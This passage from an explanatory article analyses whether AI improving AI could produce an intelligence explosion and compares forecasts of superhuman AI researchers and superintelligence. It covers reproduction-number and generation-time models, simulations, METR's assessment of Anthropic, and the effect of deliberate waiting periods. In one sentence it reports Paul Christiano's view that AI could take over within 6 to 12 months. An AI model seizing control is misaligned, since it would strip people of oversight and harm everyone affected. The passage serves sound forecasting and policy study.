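Nobody has measured *a*, and Burtsev warns against reading the years as forecasts, so the comparison between rows is more useful. When *a* is 3, the reproduction number barely exceeds one and drops back well before AGI, yet the time from AGI to superintelligence falls from 72 years to 12. When *a* is 0.5, the loop never comes close to sustaining itself, but superintelligence still arrives about 22 years sooner. The change at the threshold is gradual in this model, and a company could cross it in both directions without noticing.

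The reproduction number eventually falls below one in every row. In the fastest case, this happens about 87 per cent of the way along the scale, after superintelligence, which is too late to make much practical difference.

A new approach to building AI could also start the process again. If *a* is 3 and AI is halfway along the scale, the reproduction number has fallen back to about 0.75. A breakthrough that moved the limit from 1 to 1.5 would then raise the number to about 1.5. Burtsev therefore thinks there could be several bursts of acceleration, each ending as its ideas run out. This depends on somebody finding the new approaches. Lambert expects AI to be superb at steadily improving a known approach, but doubts that it will find the next one.

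### How quickly can one model build the next?

Many models of an intelligence explosion treat improvement as continuous, as if AI could benefit from each discovery immediately. They leave out the generation time, which is the time between one generation of AI and the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord proves that the generation time determines whether capability could, even in theory, become infinite by a definite date.

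Suppose a measure of capability starts at 2, and each six-month cycle of improvement adds the square of the measure's current value. The measure rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after two years. These numbers grow faster than any exponential, but each one is finite. If the same growth happened continuously, the measure would reach infinity after three months.

The proof is short. Only a limited number of cycles can finish before any given date if each takes at least some minimum time, and each cycle adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. To reach infinity, AI has to complete infinitely many cycles in a finite time. Writing Tₙ for the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ for the capability it adds, this requires that

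T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Cycles that start at 12 months and halve each time (12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on) meet the first condition because they add up to two years. Cycles where the nth takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on) also shrink towards zero, but too slowly to meet it, so their total grows without limit. The second condition is much easier to meet, because adding the same small amount of capability in every cycle is enough.

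Whether a system's capability would become infinite in a finite time is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, though. In one hypothetical system, capability A starts at 1 and is multiplied by 2^A in every cycle, and the nth cycle takes 1/n years. Its capability never becomes infinite, but after just over two years it is a number with 620 digits. A second system adds only 1/n to its capability in the nth cycle, but its cycles shorten very slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 years, so its capability becomes infinite after about 100 years.

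Ord concludes that growth faster than exponential but without a vertical asymptote is the normal case for AI improving AI. In continuous models it looks like a rare exception, because it needs a growth equation of a special form, such as

dA/dt = A × log A

Here the growth rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of capability, as in the earlier example where the speed-up rose linearly with the capability index. Once cycles have a minimum length, no faster-than-exponential growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

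The generation time depends on the kind of improvement. AI can rewrite the tools around a finished model much faster than it can train a new model, and better chips take longer still. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who doubled the speed of the chips they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one, then half a year, and so on, for a total of four years. In practice, the time needed to manufacture the chips would soon limit the pace.

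Burtsev calculates that, because of this waiting, a small gain can grow in each cycle by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number, however much money and labour a company adds. With a reproduction number of 2 and a cycle of half a year, which Burtsev considers plausible, gains can at most quadruple in a year. Shortening the cycle to three months could raise the limit to sixteenfold a year. If the reproduction number were only 1.06, the limit with half-year cycles would be 12 per cent a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress.

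The largest training runs take three or four months, by outside estimates. Better algorithms can shorten them, but a company that uses them this way gives up some of the capability it could have gained. If it makes training four times as efficient, it can train a model as good as the last one in one month, or a better model in four. It could also train a model with twice the last one's effective compute in two months.

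Testing and deploying a new model also take time, and some of that is people's time, which faster training doesn't reduce. Companies and governments could also lengthen the cycle on purpose. Ord mentions enforced pauses at set levels of capability and a monthly limit on capability gains. The simplest models of an intelligence explosion leave out such delays, but the delays would matter most when the rest of the cycle was fastest.

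### Three years of progress in one?

Davidson and Houlden combined several of these limits in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulation begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. The company gets no more chips after that. The outcome depends mainly on three numbers.

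| Parameter | Range | Where the estimate comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research with fixed chips | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past growth in research effort and efficiency, with adjustments |
| Possible improvement before software reaches its limits | A millionfold to 10¹⁶-fold | A comparison with human learning, and guesswork |

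The surveys behind the estimate of the initial speed-up are small. In one, five researchers guessed how much faster overall progress would be, and their answers ranged from two to 20 times. For the last parameter, Davidson and Houlden estimated that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning, then added further gains from better data and better algorithms.

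The returns in this simulation already account for a fixed supply of chips, so they work like feedback strength. They fall by the same amount with every doubling of software efficiency and reach zero when software can improve no further. Suppose the initial speed-up is 8, returns start at 1.2 and software can improve 10¹¹-fold, or about 37 doublings. The first doubling takes 11 days instead of the usual three months. After about six doublings, or roughly two months, returns fall to 1 and progress starts to slow. Progress stays faster than before automation for months afterwards, so much of the gain comes after progress has stopped accelerating.

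AI made at least three years' worth of progress within one year in about 60 per cent of the simulations, and within four months in about 40 per cent. It made ten years' worth within one year in about 20 per cent, and within four months in about 10 per cent.

AI went from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT in three years, and from there to the reasoning model o3 in another three. If AI already matched top experts in AI research, another advance of that size would probably take it far beyond them. Forethought thinks 30 years of progress in one year is out of reach without an entirely new approach, because software would have to become 10³⁰ times as efficient.

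A "year of progress" here means a tenfold increase in effective compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimate was a 26-fold increase a year. At that rate, the three years of progress equal about two years, and the ten years equal about seven.

Some of the simulation's assumptions bias it towards slower progress and others towards faster progress. It assumes the company adds no chips, but a real company would probably keep adding them, which would speed up progress. On the other side, it assumes that more labour can always partly make up for a lack of chips, and that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, test their safety or assess legal risks. The four-month results are the hardest to believe, since one large training run could take most of that time. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which the company uses part of its software gains to train models faster, and their broad conclusion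 held.

Davidson and Houlden call their work a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact figures, especially their estimate of how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Other researchers disagree with them, some expecting a smaller explosion and others a faster one. Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms, while the median forecast behind the *AI 2027* scenario is faster than about 80 per cent of Davidson and Houlden's simulations.

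### Is the loop still far too weak?

All of this assumes that AI reaches the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Naam (2026) argues that AI isn't close to it. He accepts that AI already helps improve itself and expects progress to be very fast compared with nearly any other technology. But he calculates, from the best data available in September 2026, that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

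Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that impressive AI numbers bring sharply diminishing returns. Companies need exponentially more resources to keep up their current pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Naam also saw no signs of acceleration.

The calculation draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which each point on the capability index has to add 15 per cent to research effort. If the loop were 5 to 10 times too weak, a point would now add only 1.5 to 3 per cent. That matches the estimate based on budgets, for a company that spends a tenth of its research money on running AI. The estimate based on labour uplift at Anthropic was nearly 6 per cent for the latest half-year, which would mean the loop needs to be a little less than three times as strong.

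METR published its assessment of Anthropic about six weeks after Naam's essay. The doubled pace it reports is a sign of acceleration, but Naam's readers might hesitate to rely on the assessment. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic, which had redacted the most useful evidence, was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Even if METR is right, a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself.

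The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on the blog Noahpinion, is agnostic about whether an explosion will come. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), he doubts that the safety debate should centre on the question. Introducing Naam's essay, he wrote that AI was improving so quickly that it would soon be strongly superhuman in most respects anyway.

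The best reply to Naam is that the strength of the loop can change. Cunningham and colleagues also think it is currently too weak, but they see evidence that it is getting stronger. Much of the weakness comes from the work people still do. If returns to research are about one, full automation would raise feedback strength to between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much experiments need chips. It is 0.1 to 0.2 today by Naam's figures, so automation could close most or all of the gap.

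Naam doesn't think full automation would be enough, because ideas would keep getting harder to find. So the disagreement is largely about the returns to research, and published estimates of those returns for AI range from well below one to well above it.

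## What does an acceleration today imply for forecasts?

If AI has already sped up AI research, it will probably take over that research sooner than forecasters expected, even if the speed-up never grows. What happens afterwards is harder to infer because it depends on whether the speed-up grows. The AI Futures Project now expects AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, mostly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Other serious forecasters still name dates around 2040 or 2050, though partly for different events.

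### Why automation comes closer either way

Any speed-up shortens the wait for a nearby milestone. In the earlier worked example, a gain of 60 index points took four years at the historical rate, but less than three even with a speed-up that faded. For a milestone 120 points away, how the speed-up changes over time matters far more, and the wait ranged from 13 months to almost eight years.

Davidson therefore treats METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation will come sooner, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow. AI is closer to automating the research than Davidson had thought, and it is also improving faster. But Anthropic's experience provides little evidence about whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips.

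Forecasts of short timelines didn't depend on an acceleration even before METR's report. In spring 2026 Todd thought that continuing existing trends would probably lead to something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years. An acceleration could reduce that to one or two years.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, also points out that AI could become superhuman at AI research and still be worse than people at work for which nobody has collected good training data. People who expect superintelligence to take decades often doubt the step from superhuman AI research to superhuman performance at such work. METR's report doesn't cover that step, so they could accept everything METR found without changing their forecasts.

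The AI Futures Project has separate names for the two stages. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. SAR is close to what "full automation" has meant so far, and Tadepalli treats TED-AI as superintelligence.

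### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group's forecasters, gave SAR a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. By November 10, everyone who worked on the group's new forecast thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

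Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which differ in whether they let AI speed up progress any further.

| Method | Date for SAR | Further acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | None |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 | Uplift keeps growing exponentially, with no separate effect from automation |
| Extend Anthropic's record of automated tasks | Late 2027 | None |
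| Extend the rise in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more than the last |
| Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes an explosion |
| Full model, matched to a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 | Automation keeps raising the pace |

Research taste is the judgement needed to choose a direction, design experiments and interpret the results. The simplest method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate, and estimates when it would be good enough for SAR. This gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. Since the method holds the pace constant, a forecaster can predict SAR in 2027 without believing that the speed-up is growing.

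The labour method starts from Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity and gives the latest date, even though most outsiders think those reports are too high. Lifland and colleagues think the method's exponential curve may put the date too late, so the two errors could partly cancel.

Anthropic has also published a chart of how much of its research AI does at various levels of independence. Lifland and colleagues extended it to late 2027, as did Todd. Todd's extension, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading the company's internal research by mid-2027 and possibly close to automating all of it by the end of that year.

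The method based on uplift per index point assumes that the recent rise in that quantity continues in a straight line. If the staff's reports are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI gave no meaningful help a year ago, the line is steeper and SAR arrives in July. Davidson's simple model instead forecasts superintelligence, which it puts about a year away if a software explosion happens. SAR would have to come before that.

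Most of these dates fall within a few months of one another, but the methods are not fully independent, because the index scores, staff polls and automation chart all come from Anthropic. If the company's tests or staff overestimate its models' abilities, several methods will be wrong in the same direction.

### What happens when the full model has to match 1.7

The earliest date comes from the group's full model, which simulates how automation changes the pace of research. Because the inputs are uncertain, the group runs the model many times with different values. For the November forecast, it kept only the runs in which AI had sped up overall progress 1.7-fold by that month, which is how the group interprets METR's estimates. In half of those runs, SAR arrived by February 2027.

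The February date is earlier than the one from research taste for two reasons. First, automation keeps raising the pace in the full model. Second, the histories that pass the filter tend to start from a more capable AI. In the median one, AI's research taste already matched a typical human researcher's in September 2026. That may overstate AI's ability, since METR found that AI could still contribute little on its own to the core of model training.

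When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast arrival of SAR moved later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but the typical history that reached 1.7 in November had risen even faster. Adding the second measurement therefore made the forecast less extreme, which is a good reason not to put much weight on the forecast of February.

The figure of 1.7 is also hard for outsiders to check. It depends on how fast index scores are rising (about 1.9 times as fast as before) and on AI's share of that acceleration (80 per cent). According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the new forecast, the group acknowledged that a public curve supports the first figure but that there is much less public evidence for the second.

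### Why the earlier model missed

The version of the August model that gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November its best chance, at just under 4 per cent, was Kokotajlo's.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had already put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, in large part because the group expected smaller speed-ups before that point. METR's estimate directly contradicts that expectation, since the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled while people still do part of the work.

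In August 2026 the group changed how it judged what an automated coder would require. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The old method used the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) instead used coding uplift and AI companies' revenue. Their forecast dates barely changed, and they felt somewhat more confident in the forecasts.

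Lifland and colleagues considered different input values and changes to the model's structure as explanations for the miss, but reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading candidates is that coding by AI that falls just short of an automated coder speeds up research more than the model allowed. If so, most of the 1.7 could come from coding. That would make the 1.7 a poorer guide to when AI will match researchers' judgement, because speeding up coding further adds little once coding takes almost no time.

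The other possibility is that the model was roughly right and the estimate of 1.7 is too high. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but came to favour this view after working out what the staff's reports would imply. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers, or 91 per cent of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that the researchers would agree to either.

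OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question. Their median answer was that they would give up 30 per cent of their team's compute, or 40 per cent of its headcount, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Using a model by Ryan Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that the latest AI makes each researcher only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.10 to 1.12. This probably understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already helping, and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. But a trade-off between resources is easier to think about than a multiple, and people who would answer "12 times" might give a lower figure if asked for the percentage increase (1,100 per cent).

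In the same model, doubling the usual growth rate of experiment compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Multiplying the two effects gives about 1.4, which happens to match METR's estimate when it included all developers.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery. In the six months to November, its public models went from far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic to competitive again. If better internal AI had been driving progress, the companies that had it should have pulled further ahead. But DeepMind may have had better internal models than outsiders knew, so its recovery is at most suggestive evidence that internal AI wasn't driving progress.

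### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra goes further than most of the methods above and says that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The argument starts from a labour uplift of about ten, meaning that researchers now do in roughly a month what used to take a year. Better models should shorten the work further, which brings the next models sooner, and the cycle repeats.

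The extrapolation depends on the acceleration compounding. If progress stays at twice the historical rate for a year, that year brings two years of ordinary progress, or about 30 index points. Few people would expect that alone to turn today's models into superintelligence. In the earlier example with an exponentially growing speed-up, a year brings 77 points, or five years of ordinary progress. Most of that gain depends on speed-ups that nobody has yet observed.

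Compounding also has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Rough estimates for Anthropic's latest half-year imply that each index point would have to add two or three times as much research effort as it does now for progress to keep accelerating without more staff and chips. Within a single year, a company can keep adding both, so the feedback loop could be somewhat weaker than that and still produce a large acceleration. Cotra's conclusion reasonably describes what would happen if the speed-up kept growing, but the word "naive" is fair because it might not.

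Some people now treat such an outcome as likely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than as one possibility. Small changes in an exponential's growth rate can shift the forecast dates a lot.

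### The speed-ups in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, shows how much a forecast can depend on growth in the speed-up. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated how long people would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then how much AI would shorten the work. They assumed that training compute would not increase and that the first superhuman coder, an AI that codes as well as the best human engineer but much faster and more cheaply, would arrive in March 2027.

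| Milestone | Speed-up of algorithmic progress | Human-only years to the next milestone | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

The central estimates add up to 118 years of human work. In the forecast, that work takes 13 months because the speed-up grows. If the speed-up had stayed at five, the first step, to the superhuman researcher, would have taken about ten months instead of four, and the remaining two steps would have taken almost 23 years. Superintelligence would therefore have arrived more than two decades later than forecast.

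Most of these numbers are based on judgement. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that coding would become about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. The figure of 25 relied heavily on surveys asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations. For the last step, the 80 per cent range for how long humans alone would take ran from 2.4 years to a million years. The speed-ups of 250 and 2,000 are for systems that nobody has built, and no measurement so far tests them directly.

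To compare the forecast with today's estimates, we have to separate algorithmic progress from overall progress. If AI has sped up overall progress 1.7-fold while training compute grew as before, Ho and colleagues' split of progress between algorithms and compute implies that AI has made algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast. That is a little less than half the speed-up Kokotajlo and Lifland expected from a superhuman coder.

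The AI Futures Project says the acceleration is about five months ahead of the scenario. According to 凤凰网, when the group used its current model to recreate the scenario's rough trend, overall progress reached 1.7 times its historical pace in about April 2027. The comparison is loose, though, because the original forecast had a superhuman coder improving algorithms five times as fast by March 2027. With ordinary growth in training compute, that would make overall progress about 3.2 times as fast. By that measure, today's speed-up is still well short of the scenario's value for spring 2027.

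On other measures, AI progress has been slower than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the scenario's year of explosive progress would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in compute and staff.

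### Why other forecasts are much longer

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November 2026, after METR's report. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives a chance above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, though it is unclear from Patel's summary whether that means all AI research or all work.

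Erdil's main doubt is about a software-only explosion, which would require AI to keep finding much better uses for a fixed pool of chips and a roughly fixed stock of real-world data until it had made about ten years of progress in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years and thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research.

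Even with a median of 2040, Erdil expects AI to keep improving in the meantime. By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam (the largest online store for computer games) and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Data from inside AI companies gives some support to later dates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The task lengths projected in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

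The gap between the benchmark and real work has been growing. Between June and October, the tasks AI could do at OpenAI lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If the gap were a steady 33-fold, real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, which would delay automation by the time those doublings take. Neither company is Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, but Anthropic's own evidence also comes mostly from well-specified tests.

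The most distant dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute. In April and May 2026, it asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

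That is a far broader milestone than SAR. A single occupation in which AI lacked good data, or couldn't learn enough on the job, would delay it. The condition also makes the date earlier than an unconditional one, because anyone who thinks AI may never get there this century has to leave those cases out. The panel answered about six months before METR published its findings, so we can't tell from these dates how its members would weigh the acceleration.

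Panels of this kind may be too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd concludes that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have done quite well.

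That record justifies moving the panel's dates earlier, but not necessarily to 2027. A forecaster can underestimate 18 months of steady improvement and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate.

Some people shortened their timelines considerably in the autumn. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he predicted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that AI would be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. He changed his forecast partly because of AI's progress in fields where answers are easy to check, and what that progress implied for AI research.

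| Forecaster | When | What the forecast covers | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November 2026 | AI that can replace the best AI researchers | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
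| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Explosion leading to AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if this century |
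| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if this century |

### How to combine the cases

Nobody knows whether the speed-up will grow, stay constant or fade, so a forecast should include all three cases. A forecaster can work out the chance that AI reaches the milestone by each date in each case, and then take a weighted average of those chances. This is better than calculating a single date from the average speed-up, which may not describe any of the cases. In the worked example, the speed-ups after 60 points are 12.1, 2 and 1.1, but their average is about 5.

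Suppose superintelligence is equally likely to be any distance from 30 to 150 index points away. At the historical rate of 15 points a year, the median date is six years from now. A constant twofold speed-up reduces that to three years, a fading speed-up to 4.9 years, and an exponentially growing speed-up to just over one year. The table shows mixtures of the three cases, with the weight not given to the growing case split equally between the other two.

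| Weight on a growing speed-up | Chance within one year | Chance within two years | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 3.6 years |
| 10% | 4% | 28% | 3.3 years |
| 30% | 12% | 44% | 2.4 years |
| 60% | 23% | 68% | 1.1 years |

The chance of superintelligence within one year comes entirely from the growing case, because neither of the other cases gains more than 30 points in that time. Raising the weight on the growing case from 10 to 30 per cent therefore triples that chance, but moves the median by only ten months. The median depends on the slower cases until the growing case has nearly half the weight, after which it drops quickly.

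A forecaster can therefore take an imminent explosion seriously and still have a distant median date, as Erdil does. If the events in his two forecasts roughly coincide, he puts about 20 per cent of the probability in the two years before 2029 and another 30 per cent over the following decade or so. Kokotajlo puts more than half the probability on the fast path, so his median falls on that path. Patel notes that the two men don't see the difference between their probabilities as huge, although their median dates are more than a decade apart.

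The example puts superintelligence closer than Erdil or the panel would, because even its slow cases assume a doubled pace and at most 150 points left to gain. A forecaster who thinks AI lacks some ability that a capability index doesn't measure should add a case in which superintelligence arrives much later. Giving that case a large weight would make the median much later, but would reduce the chances of an early arrival only in proportion to the weight.

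Forecasters should reweight the cases according to how likely the new evidence was under each. Suppose a forecaster gave the growing case 20 per cent before METR's report, and thinks the findings were twice as likely if the speed-up is growing as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which raises the weight to 33 per cent. The three cases look much alike in their first few months, so one report from one company can't justify a much larger change without other reasons. The report can justify a large change in the estimate of the current pace, which affects every case and brings the median forward even if the weights stay the same.

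### What deliberate slowing does to the dates

Companies and governments can also deliberately change the pace, and most of the short forecasts assume they won't change it much. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

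Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Both delays are longer than the wait itself, but far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse.

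A waiting period has more effect when progress is faster. At 30 index points a year, a model that is 60 days older is about 5 points weaker, so in the example with an exponentially growing speed-up, research would go 14 per cent slower. At 300 points a year, the older model would be 49 points weaker and research would go less than a quarter as fast. If the speed-up didn't grow with capability, using an older model wouldn't slow research.

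Stronger measures could delay superintelligence for longer, if anyone adopts them. The investment group Macroscopic Ventures commissioned Swift Centre forecasters to estimate the chance of this. The forecasters gave a 19 per cent chance of a delay of a year or more, whether voluntary or required by law, according to Oscar's *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Adding their estimates to the AI Futures Project's forecast makes its median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later.

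An unlikely delay can move the median that much because a median can be sensitive to a modest loss of early probability. If TED-AI had a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2028 and slowing pushed a fifth of those cases to 2028 or later, the chance would fall to 40 per cent, and the median could move later by most of a year.

Oscar's calculation treats a slowdown as equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. In practice, a visible acceleration might persuade governments to act, but would also give them less time. If they mostly failed to act in time, the possibility of a slowdown would make the median date later but barely change the earliest dates.

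Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement. If an agreement held for many years, it would change the forecast dates more than any of the disagreements about Anthropic's current speed-up.
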